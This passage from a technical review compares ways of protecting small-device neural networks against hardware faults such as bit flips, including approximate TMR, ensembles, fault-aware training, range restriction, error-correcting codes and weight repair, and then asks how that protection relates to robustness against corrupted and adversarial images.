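Ensemble members can differ in size. Saikawa and Tomioka (2024), in *Approximated Triple Modular Redundancy of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Residual Quantization*, keep one 8-bit network and give each convolutional layer two backups with the same weights rounded to between 3 and 7 bits. As in TMR, the backups share the main network's own mistakes.

The circuit cannot use an ordinary majority vote because rounded copies never match the original exactly. It scales each backup's output to match the main layer's and calculates the average absolute difference between them. If both backups differ from the main layer by more than a set threshold, the circuit treats the main layer as faulty and uses one backup's output or the average of both. If only one backup exceeds the threshold, the circuit ignores that backup. Saikawa and Tomioka set the thresholds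 to give a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

They simulated this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the undamaged network is 91.8% accurate. In one layer at a time, they flipped a bit in between 1% and 20% of the main layer's output values. At 20%, they obtained these accuracies:

| Damaged layer | No backup | 3-bit backups | 4-bit backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 39.7% | 70.3% | 89.9% |
| Early layer | 81.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
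| Middle layer | 84.0% | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Late layer | 66.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% |

The backups helped less when there were fewer errors, because the circuit often failed to detect the errors. With 8% of the first layer's outputs damaged, accuracy was 74.3% without backups and only 75.8% with 4-bit ones. With 15% damaged, the 4-bit backups restored accuracy to 89.9%, higher than with 8% damaged. With 5% damaged, even 7-bit backups raised accuracy only from 82.2% to 85.2%.

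Saikawa and Tomioka also tried residual quantization, which rounds a value, then rounds the remaining error and adds the two results. For the first layer, this raised accuracy with 4-bit backups to 92.3%. But applying it to both inputs and weights requires four 4-bit convolutions instead of one, which is about as much multiplication as one 8-bit convolution, so the backup no longer saves much computation compared with a full copy.

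With 4-bit backups, each weight takes 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 bits, compared with 8 for one INT8 network and 24 for TMR. The design uses half the memory of an FP32 network and twice that of an INT8 one. Reducing precision shrinks multipliers more than memory, because multiplier complexity grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. By that measure, the three convolutions need about 1.5 times the multiplier hardware of one INT8 convolution, compared with three times for TMR.

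These are estimates, since Saikawa and Tomioka simulated the design in software and left area and power measurements for later. They also damaged only the main layer's outputs. Faults in the backups, the comparison circuit or the thresholds could give different results.

### Costs that a memory total leaves out

An ensemble with the same number of weights as a single network usually produces more activations. If each of $N$ members keeps $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the channels, the total number of activations is

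$$N \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

times that of the original network. Four members therefore write and read about twice as many activations. In the two-member version of LeNet-5, the convolutional layers produce 8,432 values per image instead of 6,424, an increase of 31%.

This matters because activations can outnumber weights. The first layer of LeNet-5 has 156 weights and biases but produces 4,704 activations, and each activation takes twice as many bits as a weight in the format Ponzina uses. Every ensemble member also has to read the input image. The increase is greater for full-sized binary members, because five of them produce five times as many activations as one network.

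If the device runs the members one after another, it can reuse the same activation memory, and the peak requirement is lower than for the original network. Running them together is faster but requires storing all their activations at once.

An ensemble can take longer to run even if the number of multiplications stays the same, because the device has to start $N$ times as many layers, and each is narrower. Small layers often leave part of a wide accelerator idle. On a simulated accelerator that computes inside its memory, Ponzina found that single networks ran only 9.9 times faster with 32 times as many memory blocks. Narrower members would probably use such hardware even less efficiently unless several ran in parallel. Whether EPFL is right that E2CNN does not slow processing therefore depends on both the network and the hardware.

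Ponzina and colleagues report energy savings of 39.9 to 83.6% for quantized ensembles with inexact multipliers, but they count only the energy of multiplication. They acknowledge that moving data can use most of the energy on a single-core processor. Most of the largest saving came from quantization, which cut the multiplication energy of VGG16 by nearly 80% before they added inexact multipliers.

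Training takes longer too, because the designer has to train every member. Zhu and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 member for another 100 epochs (passes through the training data), or 3,200 in total for 32 members. Training usually happens once, on a large computer, so it adds no work for the device. The total training time grows if the designer has to retrain the ensemble for each new camera or location.

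An ensemble can have an advantage on a device that keeps learning after deployment. With E-QUARTIC, the device can retrain the last layers of one member while the others process images. Retraining adds only 0.04% to the energy and running time if the device already runs all the members.

### What the comparisons hold equal

Each of these designs looks good by at least one measure, but the studies hold different things equal:

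| Design | Memory compared with one network | Accuracy without faults | Faults tested | Energy or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2CNN, two members (Ponzina) | Same | 0 to 1.4 points higher | Simulated memory errors | Estimated for memory |
| E2CNN, four members (Zhang and colleagues) | Same | 0.6 to 5.8 points lower | None | Tested on a microcontroller |
| E-QUARTIC, four members (Zhang and colleagues) | 29 to 55% less | 0.2 to 0.9 points higher | None | Tested on a microcontroller |
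| BENN, five members (Zhu and colleagues) | Nominally the same as one 5-bit network | About 6 points higher | None | Not measured |
| Approximate TMR, 4-bit backups (Saikawa and Tomioka) | Twice one INT8 network | About the same | Flips in the outputs of one layer | Not measured |

None of these studies compares a single network, TMR, small varied members and low-bit members at equal memory and equal energy under the same faults. E-QUARTIC, presented in 2025, has the most realistic measurements of resource use but no fault tests. The E2CNN results cover both energy and faults, but only in simulation and only for memory.

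For now, the evidence favours two to four small members when the original network is larger than its task requires. Splitting a network that is already compact can reduce accuracy more than the faults would, unless the designer prunes and trains the members as carefully as Zhang and colleagues did. A fair test should also include a single network that uses its spare bits for protection. SECDED adds an eighth to the memory, so pruning about 11% of the weights would make room for it.

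## The case for protecting a single network

Supporters of protecting a single network argue that running several to tolerate faults uses a lot of resources. Most faults in one network do no harm, and measures that use few resources can deal with many of the others. For a network of 5 million INT8 weights, two extra copies add 80 Mbit of memory, while a SECDED code adds 5 Mbit. Engineers apply some measures during training, so these add nothing to the device.

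### Fault-aware training

Fault-aware training exposes a network to simulated faults while it learns. In *FAT*, Ussama Zahid and colleagues inserted layers that corrupt activations. For each training image, these layers replace every value in randomly chosen channels with a constant, as a broken processing element would. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error under these faults. It sends no correction back through the corrupted channels, because their original values did not affect the output.

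This stops the network from relying too heavily on any one channel. It also reduces overfitting, so accuracy without faults rose slightly in most tests. The best results came from corrupting one layer per epoch and choosing a probability between 1 and 10%. To test the networks, the researchers forced each channel in turn to each possible value:

| Task and number format | Ordinary training, no fault | Ordinary training, worst stuck channel | Fault-aware training, no fault | Fault-aware training, worst stuck channel |
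|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1-bit weights and activations | 84.57% | 50.83% | 85.07% | 81.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 1-bit weights, 2-bit activations | 87.46% | 64.41% | 88.31% | 84.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-bit weights and activations | 88.25% | 67.98% | 88.96% | 86.07% |
| Traffic signs, 1-bit weights and activations | 98.11% | 95.89% | 98.70% | 98.00% |
| 1,000 classes of photographs, DoReFa-Net | 54.16% | 22.80% | 54.19% | 49.92% |

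The gain in the first row is partly due to an unusually fragile baseline. Its worst-case accuracy of 50.83% came from a stuck channel in one particular layer, and a stuck channel in any other layer left accuracy at 76% or more. Gambardella and colleagues had earlier trained the same architecture to a lower accuracy, yet its worst case was 73.01%. Fault-aware training still improves on that by eight points.

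Zahid and colleagues also combined fault-aware training with redundancy. They ranked the channels by the damage a fault in each could do and triplicated only the worst ones. Keeping the worst-case error of the 2-bit network at 13.84% would require triplicating 278 channels after ordinary training but only two after fault-aware training. They conclude that redundant systems built from networks trained this way reach higher worst-case accuracy with less hardware.

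Nearly all of that saving comes from the training, since one fault-aware version already had a worst-case error of 13.93% without triplication. The hardware estimate also comes from a model in which every multiplication has its own circuit. On a small device, several channels share each circuit, so protecting two channels could take more hardware than the model predicts.

Dropout2D, a simpler method that sets random channels to zero during training and is normally used to reduce overfitting, protected against stuck channels about as well as fault-aware training. Its worst case was better in four of five networks, by up to about one point. Zahid and colleagues did not expect this, because the networks trained with it also tolerated channels stuck at large values, which had never occurred in training.

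The choice of fault to simulate during training mattered more when a broken connection between layers corrupted one pixel position in every channel. In the 2-bit network, the worst such fault reduced accuracy to 71.34% after ordinary training, 83.71% after training with Dropout2D and 88.00% after training with that same fault. Training therefore helps most when the designer knows how the hardware is likely to fail.

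Toon Vinck and colleagues applied the idea to random bit flips in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*. They flipped a fixed number of bits, scattered across an INT8 network, each time it processed an input. With a 1% loss of accuracy allowed, a small digit classifier withstood over 50% more flips after fault-aware training, and MobileNetV2 withstood three times as many. The training did not reduce accuracy when there were no faults.

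These gains apply when the designer knows the fault rate, because the researchers trained and tested each version with the same number of flips. They also had to leave out the 32-bit biases and sums, where flips caused errors so large that the quantization scales became unstable during training. They assumed that hardware protects those values. The training therefore does not protect the accumulators, which Jonckers and colleagues identified as the weak point.

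### Wider margins without simulated faults

Injecting bit flips during training can be slow, because the software has to decide at random whether to flip each bit. Zahid and colleagues avoided most of this work by making one decision per channel. Instead of injecting flips, Mikail Yayla and Akash Kumar propose in *MCEL* to train the network for a larger margin, which is the gap between its two highest class scores. The network chooses the class with the highest score, so a bit flip changes the answer only if it closes that gap.

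Their method changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If $i$ is the correct class and $\tilde y_j$ the score of class $j$, the loss for one image is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\,m-(\tilde y_i - \tilde y_j)}\right), \qquad \tilde y_j = L \tanh\left(\frac{y_j}{L}\right).$$

Setting $m$ to 0 gives the standard cross-entropy loss, apart from the limit on the scores. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 3. The standard loss is 0.05, so training has little left to improve. With $m = 4$ the loss is 1.31, so training continues to widen the lead.

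The tanh function keeps each raw score $y_j$ between $-L$ and $L$. Without this limit, the network could widen its margins by multiplying every score by ten, which would also multiply the errors from bit flips by ten. Shifting all the scores together would not change this loss, although Yayla and Kumar give the possibility of such a shift as their reason for the limit. They set $L$ to 100, which gives the scores a full range of 200, and mostly used values of $m$ up to 192. Values of $m$ above 200 made no measurable difference, except in a binary network that classifies clothing, where 256 gave more tolerance than 192.

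The largest highlighted gain was for a network with 4-bit weights that classifies clothing. With 1% of its weight bits flipped, its accuracy was 15.32% higher than with standard training. Its average margin was about 20 times as wide as with standard training. On two harder tasks, the margins were only about three times as wide, and the networks tolerated fewer errors. Gains were also smaller with 8-bit weights, the format that designers of small devices use most.

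MCEL needs no extra memory or time on the device, because it changes only training. However, Yayla and Kumar compared it with standard training, not fault-aware training, so their results don't show that wider margins can replace simulated faults. A BER of 1% is also extreme, since Ponzina's figures for low-voltage SRAM reach only 0.2% at 600 millivolts. MCEL works only for classifiers, and Yayla and Kumar tested only bit flips in weights.

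### Range restriction

Range restriction limits the damage from a very large wrong value. Before deployment, the engineer runs the network on ordinary images and records the smallest and largest activation in each layer. The device then replaces any value outside these limits with the nearest limit. If a flipped exponent bit turns an activation of 0.5 into $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ and the limit is 8, the next layer receives 8, which is still wrong but no larger than a normal activation. Engineers can also treat an out-of-range value as an alarm, and some safety arguments rely on these alarms.

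Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino (2025) tested two such methods in *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs*. Ranger adds limits to a trained network, while Adaptive Clipper builds them into the activation functions and retrains the network. The researchers also tested a median filter, a reordering of layers called Swap ReLU6, and software TMR, which computes every neuron three times. They applied each technique to five FP32 image classifiers.

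They report that range restriction achieved "up to 58.23% greater mitigation effectiveness". This figure comes from LeNet-5 with Adaptive Clipper, where the share of flips in weights that left the output completely unchanged rose by 58.23 percentage points. Most of those flips had never changed a prediction:

| Effect of a flipped weight bit in LeNet-5 | Change with Adaptive Clipper |
|---|---|
| Masked: output unchanged | up 58.23 points |
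| Tolerable: numbers change but the prediction does not | down 55.78 points |
| Critical: prediction changes | down 2.46 points, from 3.31% to 0.85% |

Cutting critical faults by about three quarters is a good result, but the other networks improved much less. Critical faults fell from 9.87% to 8.87% in ResNet-18 with Adaptive Clipper, and from 11.13% to 11.01% in SqueezeNet with Ranger. The rate in MobileNetV2 hardly changed, because its activation functions already cap their outputs at 6.

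Range restriction often made critical faults less harmful without preventing them. When Esposito and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of a weight in SqueezeNet, the network lost 42% of its accuracy without protection and 21% with Adaptive Clipper. In MobileNetV2, the loss fell from 17% to 7%, but this overstates the benefit because retraining had already lowered the network's accuracy without faults from 78.99% to 74.46%. After the flip, the protected network was only about 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the unprotected one.

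The researchers also imitated a broken core in a graphics processor, which corrupts blocks of activations. The table shows the share of accuracy lost at the highest error rate they tested:

| Network | No protection | Ranger | Adaptive Clipper | Software TMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 28.5% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| SqueezeNet | 37.9% | 13.1% | 8.5% | 37.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 18.9% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
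| MobileNetV2 | 24.4% | 20.3% | 16.7% | 11.9% |
| MnasNet | 51.8% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 40.1% |

This is some of the best evidence for protecting one network. On three of the five networks, range restriction lost less accuracy than software TMR, although TMR adds about 200% to the running time and the two range methods add only 0.3 to 7.5%. Esposito and colleagues estimated these overheads by counting operations rather than timing them. TMR probably did badly because the simulated errors hit more than one of its three results. However, TMR masked all single flips in weights, and neither range method helped MnasNet here.

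An INT8 network has less to gain from activation clipping, because it already clips its activations when it converts the 32-bit sums back to 8 bits. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) argue in *FKeras* that clipping is therefore not an option for heavily quantized networks. Limits tighter than the 8-bit range might still catch some errors, but Esposito and colleagues leave quantized networks to future work.

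Ma and Bloom add that clipping can harm regression, where a network predicts a quantity such as a temperature. If clipping leaves an activation somewhat too small, the error directly affects a regression network's answer, whereas a classifier's answer stays the same as long as the same class scores highest.

### Memory codes and their weakness

SECDED gets cheaper as memory words get longer. To locate one flipped bit among $k$ data bits, a code needs $r$ check bits with $2^r \geq k + r + 1$, because each possible position must produce a different pattern of mismatches. One more check bit allows it to detect two flips:

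| Data bits per word | INT8 weights per word | Check bits | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 63% |
| 32 | 4 | 7 | 22% |
| 64 | 8 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 128 | 16 | 9 | 7% |

Against isolated flips, the common 64-bit version works very well. A network of 5 million INT8 weights fills 625,000 words, each 72 bits long with its check bits. If flips are independent and the BER is $p$, the expected number of words with at least two flips is about

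$$625{,}000 \times \frac{72 \times 71}{2}\,p^2.$$

At a BER of $10^{-5}$, the unprotected weights contain about 400 flipped bits. With SECDED, the expected number of uncorrectable words is 0.16. This number grows with the square of the BER, so it rises to 16 at $10^{-4}$.

This calculation fails when one particle flips neighbouring bits. In the simulations by Ma and Bloom, a strike flips 2.65 bits on average. A third of strikes flip more than one bit, and these cause about three quarters of all flips. Without interleaving, most of these multi-bit strikes put two or more flips in one word, which SECDED cannot correct. It can also treat three flips as a single error and change a correct bit. The device can reload a damaged word only if it has a clean copy.

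The overhead also depends on whether the hardware supports the code. The K26 module's main memory has no check bits, so a designer would have to encode and check the weights in software or in FPGA logic.

### Protecting only the sensitive bits

Selective hardening protects only the bits whose flips do the most damage. Weng and colleagues developed FKeras to find those bits, mainly for ECON-T, a chip that will compress data inside a particle detector at CERN. The chip has 25 nanoseconds for each input and an area of 4 square millimetres. Its designers triplicated the weights. Without protection, particles would flip one of the network's 12,720 weight bits about every 15 seconds, or 960 times in the four hours between reloads.

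FKeras ranks the weights by the curvature of the loss. When a flip changes a weight by $\Delta$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx g\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,\Delta^2,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss for that weight and $h$ its curvature. Training stops where the slopes are small, so the curvature often decides how much damage a flip does. FKeras estimates a score for every weight from the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. It then lists the top bits of all the weights in order of that score, followed by all the second bits, and so on.

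The researchers checked this ranking by flipping every bit in turn. They called a bit sensitive if flipping it raised the average error at all or, in the image classifier, changed any of 8,313 correct answers:

| Network | Weight bits | Share that are sensitive | Sensitive bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECON-T, small | 10,240 | 100% | 10,240 |
| ECON-T, medium | 12,720 | 63.5% | 8,080 |
| ECON-T, large | 61,344 | 6.5% | about 4,000 |
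| CIFAR-10 classifier | 459,520 | 82.7% | about 380,000 |

The large ECON-T network has six times as many bits as the small one but fewer than half as many sensitive bits, and it is more accurate. This counts against dividing a network into an ensemble of small ones, although an ensemble can outvote one damaged member.

In the medium network, the top bits of the 6-bit weights make up a sixth of the weight memory but caused 71% of the total added error. Triplicating only those bits would add 33% to the weight memory, compared with 200% for triplicating every bit. Weng and colleagues report that triplicating only the most sensitive weights saves area without affecting accuracy.

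Simply taking the top bits first works almost as well as using the researchers' curvature score. For the medium network, the rank correlation between predicted and measured damage was 0.57 with this rule and 0.61 with the score. The score is more useful for choosing among the top bits. Both methods can miss damaging lower bits, as the same group's PrioriFI tests later showed.

For weights in ordinary memory, SECDED is a better choice than triplicating the top bits, since it adds 12.5% to storage and corrects any single flip in a word. Selective triplication is more attractive in a design such as ECON-T, which uses every weight in the same clock cycle, so SECDED would need a separate decoder for every word.

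### Repairing weights while the network runs

A device can look for errors in the calculation itself as well as in memory. Ma and Bloom describe checksums for this purpose, known as algorithm-based fault tolerance. Suppose a layer computes $y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j$. Before deployment, the engineer adds up the weights that apply to each input, giving $c_j = \sum_i w_{ij}$. On the device, the outputs must then satisfy

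$$\sum_i y_i = \sum_j c_j x_j.$$

In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, this check adds 256 multiplications to the existing 65,536, an increase of 0.4%. It can reveal a faulty multiplier or accumulator as well as a flipped weight. It works well for INT8 networks because integer sums are exact, so the device does not have to allow for rounding. However, a mismatch does not show which weight is wrong, and bits in the checksums can also flip.

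Ma and Bloom propose Projection Healing, a method for repairing the weights without a copy or a stored code. It trains the network so that the weights leading into each neuron follow a fairly smooth pattern. A flipped bit then stands out as a spike, and the device can estimate the right value from the undamaged weights.

The smooth pattern is a sum of 32 cosine waves of fixed shape. For a neuron with 256 inputs, 32 numbers therefore describe most of the information in 256 weights, and the rest is redundancy that the device can use for repair. Before each layer runs, the method works as follows:

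1. The device fits the 32 waves to the neuron's weights.
2. It calculates how far each weight is from the fitted pattern, squares this distance and divides it by the square of the largest weight.
3. If the largest result is above 0.18 and more than twice the average, it treats the group as damaged.
4. It sets the weights with results above about 0.35 to zero and fits the waves again, so that the wrong values cannot distort the new pattern.
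5. It replaces those weights with values from the second fit.

The device repairs the layer's output sums in a similar way. It can generate the cosine waves from a formula, so a particle cannot permanently damage them.

With these thresholds, the device repairs only large errors. It replaces a weight only if the weight is wrong by at least about 59% of the largest weight in its group. In INT8, flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps, or about 100% of the largest weight. Flipping the second bit moves it by about 50%, which is usually too little to trigger a replacement. This is a sensible compromise because the top bit contributes three quarters of the expected squared error, but it leaves many flips unrepaired.

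The training has to prepare the network for the repair, so it penalizes weights and layer outputs that do not fit the waves, as well as groups in which one weight is much larger than the rest. It also uses a form of fault-aware training that blanks out a block of inputs or weights, or reverses the signs of a block of weights. Each training step runs the network four times instead of once, and forcing weights into a smooth pattern can reduce accuracy somewhat.

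Ma and Bloom tested the method on six regression tasks. They measured how much longer a device could run between scrubs before its prediction error rose by a set amount. The table shows the median across the six tasks:

| Permitted rise in prediction error | Projection Healing | SECDED |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.04 times as long | 1.62 times as long |
| 50% | 1.96 times as long | 1.07 times as long |

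The repair accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding only the repair to a network with fault-aware training reduced the total excess error by about 23%, which is useful but much less than the table might suggest.

The comparison with SECDED also depends on the simulated bursts. If multi-bit strikes cause three quarters of the flipped bits and SECDED cannot correct those bits, it corrects only the remaining quarter. Interleaving would let SECDED correct many of those bursts and could reverse the ranking. Projection Healing is therefore most promising for cheap memory that has neither an error-correcting code nor interleaving, which is the case Ma and Bloom had in mind.

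Several other conditions favour the method. The simulations protect the scales, inject no faults into activations, and assume that the working copy of the repaired weights stays correct. The networks consist of fully connected layers, and weight repair does nothing in a layer whose neurons have very few inputs. Nobody has shown that the method works for the convolutional image classifiers used in most of the other studies.

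A designer should also compare the repair with more frequent scrubbing. A repair that doubles the time allowed between scrubs gives the same benefit as scrubbing twice as often, so a device with a safe, clean copy of the network and time to read it may not need the repair. The longer interval is worth much more for a satellite that must wait for a new copy from the ground.

### When several networks do better

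Protecting weights and activations does not help when the accelerator stops. Vinck and colleagues assume that hardware protects the control logic, and Projection Healing needs a working processor. In the FPGA tests by Souvatzoglou and colleagues, crashes outnumbered changed digits six to one, so preventing every changed digit would have removed only a seventh of the failures.

An ensemble can continue through such a stall if its members have separate accelerators, as one did when Gao and colleagues stopped one member's clock. A single network has to wait for a watchdog to restart the device. Repairs can cause a similar delay. Rajagede and colleagues tested a single network with checksums, and it missed some deadlines for this reason.

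An ensemble can keep running through a stall if its members are on separate accelerators. But if a small device runs them all in turn on one accelerator, a stall stops every member, and the ensemble has to wait for the same restart as a single network. A designer who worries mainly about stalls could instead keep one protected network on the accelerator and a small backup on the main processor. The backup would be less accurate, but it would only have to answer until the accelerator restarts.

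## Whether tolerance of hardware faults carries over to disturbed inputs

A network that tolerates hardware faults does not necessarily tolerate disturbed inputs. Training against one can even make the other worse, according to experiments that tested both on the same networks. Three kinds of disturbance matter for a small device:

- Common corruptions, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or heavy image compression, make the image worse but leave the object in it.
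- A shift in the kind of data means that the device meets images unlike those in its training set, for example when a farmer moves a fruit detector to an orchard with another variety. Every image may be perfectly sharp.
- Adversarial inputs are images that an attacker has changed slightly to cause a wrong answer. A person may not notice the change.

*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) treats adversarial changes as faults in the input. It concludes that modern networks may have some built-in tolerance of internal faults but do not yet tolerate input faults convincingly.

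### Flipped weights and changed pixels

A flipped weight affects every later image until something rewrites it, but in an ensemble it damages only one member, and the others can outvote it. A blurred image reaches every member, so three identical copies make the same mistake and the voter detects no disagreement. ECC and scrubbing don't help either, because they restore stored weights, which the blur doesn't change.

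The sizes of the errors differ too. Take a neuron that reads 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Suppose that most of its weights are about 0.05 in size and the largest is 0.2:

| Disturbance | Change in the neuron's sum |
|---|---|
| The top bit of one INT8 weight flips | at most about 0.2 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1, up or down at random | about 0.14 |
| An attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 in the most harmful direction | about 3.9 |

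Random changes mostly cancel, whereas the attacker makes them add up. The flip affects one neuron, while changed pixels affect every neuron in the layer. (An attacker cannot choose the worst direction for all of those neurons at once, so most of their sums will change by less than 3.9.)

Both kinds of error then pass through the same later layers. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, derived upper limits on the resulting errors. Let $\|W^m\|$ be the largest total of absolute weights leading into any neuron of layer $m$. In simplified form, if each input changes by at most $\epsilon_x$, or each weight in layer $N$ by at most $\epsilon_N$, the error in any output of an $L$-layer network is at most

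$$\epsilon_x \prod_{m=1}^{L}\|W^m\| \quad\text{(inputs)}, \qquad \epsilon_N\,\|z^{N-1}\|_1 \prod_{m=N+1}^{L}\|W^m\| \quad\text{(weights)},$$

where $\|z^{N-1}\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute activations that enter layer $N$. Both limits contain the weights of the later layers, so keeping those small should help against both disturbances.

However, the two limits can also move separately. In a ReLU network without biases, an engineer could divide all first-layer weights by ten and multiply all second-layer weights by ten. The network would give the same output for every image, disturbed or not, but a fixed change in a first-layer weight would do ten times as much damage. Tolerance of disturbed inputs therefore cannot determine tolerance of weight errors in general. (INT8 flips are an exception to this example, because the scale shrinks along with the weights and so does the error.)

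Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, compared how bit flips and disturbed inputs change the activations of three object detectors and two image classifiers, all in FP32. Critical bit flips typically changed a few activations greatly, while noise, blur and low contrast shifted many activations slightly. Range restriction works better against bit flips than against disturbed inputs because its limits catch one enormous value but let through thousands of slightly wrong ones.

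Geissler and colleagues used the difference to build a detector for both. It adds up the activations of each channel and checks how the totals are distributed, using two to four measurements from two or three layers. On average, it caught at least about 96% of the critical errors in each network, and at least 92% of its alarms were correct. Critical errors are much rarer on a real device than in this test, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false. An INT8 network would also produce smaller peaks, which might be harder to detect.

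Some hardware faults disturb the input itself. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) notes that bit errors can cause impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit pixel changes its brightness by 128 steps out of 255. A single particle strike would corrupt only one or a few pixels of one frame, but image memory run at low voltage could corrupt many.

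### Why ensembles help less against a shared disturbance

Suppose that a disturbance adds an error of variance $\sigma^2$ to each member's score, and that the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. Averaging $N$ members leaves a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

Independent bit flips in separate memories cause errors with a correlation near 0 between members, so averaging three members cuts the error variance to a third of a single member's. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to two thirds, and with 0.9 only to 93%. Adding members cannot bring it below $\rho\sigma^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma^2$ is a single member's error variance. Fog and blur affect every member's input, so the members' errors will usually be correlated. The traffic-sign networks of Wen and colleagues shared many mistakes even on ordinary images.

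Using small members can cancel this benefit. With three members and an error correlation of 0.5, the ensemble does no better than one large network once each member's error variance is 1.5 times the large network's. Sharing the early layers saves memory but raises the correlation, because errors made there reach every member. It also weakens the ensemble's tolerance of hardware faults, since a corrupted weight in a shared layer affects every member, as a blurred image does. A designer who shares layers should therefore protect them first.

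Averaging can also improve calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose three members classify a foggy image, and each gives 90% confidence to a different class and 5% to each of the other two. The average confidence in each class is then 33%, so the device can treat the answer as unreliable. If all three give 90% confidence to the same wrong class, the average stays at 90% and the device can't detect the error from the confidence.

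*Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, by Chan, Narayanan and colleagues, gives an example of useful disagreement. They trained seven traffic-sign classifiers on data with half the labels wrong. Four of them misread a speed limit sign, but they gave four different wrong labels, so the system could have alerted the driver. Random labelling mistakes probably scatter the wrong answers more than fog does. Fog may cause every member to misread a speed limit of 80 as 60, so a designer has to measure how correlated the members' errors are on corrupted images, using the members that the device will run.

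### Low precision under noise, blur and fog

The evidence on quantization and common image corruptions is mixed, but on the whole it does not show that low precision protects networks against them. The standard test applies 15 corruptions to ordinary test photographs at five levels of severity. *RobustMQ* (2023) compares floating-point and quantized versions of four architectures, with three quantization methods and four bit widths. The quantized networks were more vulnerable to corruptions, and they did worse with fewer bits. Impulse noise did the most harm in three of the four architectures, and changes in brightness did the least in all four.

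The quantized networks were also more vulnerable to "systematic noise", the small differences that arise when a device decodes or resizes images with different software from that used in training. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models* (2023), which seems to describe an earlier version of the same benchmark, identifies nearest-neighbour resizing as especially harmful. This method is attractive on small devices because it is among those that need the least computation. A designer can avoid the problem by using the same resizing method in training.

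A likely reason for the effect of bit width is that the activation scales are fixed in advance using ordinary images. Suppose a layer's activations normally run from 0 to 6 and fog shrinks them to between 0 and 1.5. An 8-bit format still has 64 levels in that interval, but a 2-bit format has levels only at 0, 2, 4 and 6, so every activation rounds to 0 or 2.

Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compressed three image classifiers in 15 ways each, using quantization, pruning, clustering (which makes groups of weights share one value) and combinations of these. Their measure was the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption $c$, it divides the compressed network's error rate $E$, added up over the five severities $s$, by that of the original network:

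$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s} E^{\text{compressed}}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s} E^{\text{original}}_{s,c}}.$$

A value below 100 means fewer mistakes on corrupted images than the original network made. On CIFAR-10, 31 of the 45 compressed networks scored 100 or less, and the share on CIFAR-100 was the same. But accuracy on clean images explains much of this:

| INT8 network, CIFAR-10 | mCE | Clean accuracy, compressed | Clean accuracy, original |
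|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pruned and clustered | 76.7 | 92.7% | 88% |
| MobileNetV2, pruned | 78.3 | 94.3% | 90% |
| VGG-19, pruned and clustered | 98.4 | 74.2% | 72% |
| ResNet-50, quantization only | 201.7 | 62.9% | 88% |

Networks that did better on corrupted images also did better on clean ones, probably because most of the compression methods include extra training. In the first row, clean errors fell by 39% and corruption errors by only 23%, so there is no sign of a separate gain in robustness. A fair comparison would give the original network the same extra training.

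The last row is misleading in the other direction. It shows quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding while the network learns. Networks trained this way had the highest average clean accuracy before the final conversion to INT8, so a loss this large after it suggests a problem with the conversion rather than an ordinary effect of using 8 bits. Simple INT8 conversion after training, a common choice on small devices, raised the corruption error of all three networks on CIFAR-100.

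The number of bits may matter less if the network adapts to the images it receives. *Frequency Composition for Compressed and Domain-Adaptive Neural Networks* (2025) tests a method that adjusts the network during use, using ResNet-18 on corrupted photographs from 1,000 classes. With one quantization method, accuracy was 31.7% at 2 bits, 33.7% at 4 bits and 34.4% at 8 bits. With another, it was 34.3%, 33.8% and 34.5%. One version without adaptation reached 22.4%.

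Adaptation can conflict with protection against hardware faults. If the device changes its stored parameters as it adapts, scrubbing from the original copy will erase those changes, and the old checksums will no longer match. The device would need to update its clean copy and checksums after each change, and a fault during the update could corrupt the copy too.

### How rounding can hide gradients

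The *RobustMQ* benchmark also found that quantized networks resisted adversarial inputs better than floating-point ones, and that fewer bits gave more resistance. This result is harder to interpret, because rounding can make an attack fail without making the network safe.

Most attacks use the gradient, which shows how the loss changes when each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image $x$ in one step:

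$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change per pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually does more damage. It starts from a random point near the image, takes many small steps, and after each step brings every pixel back within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

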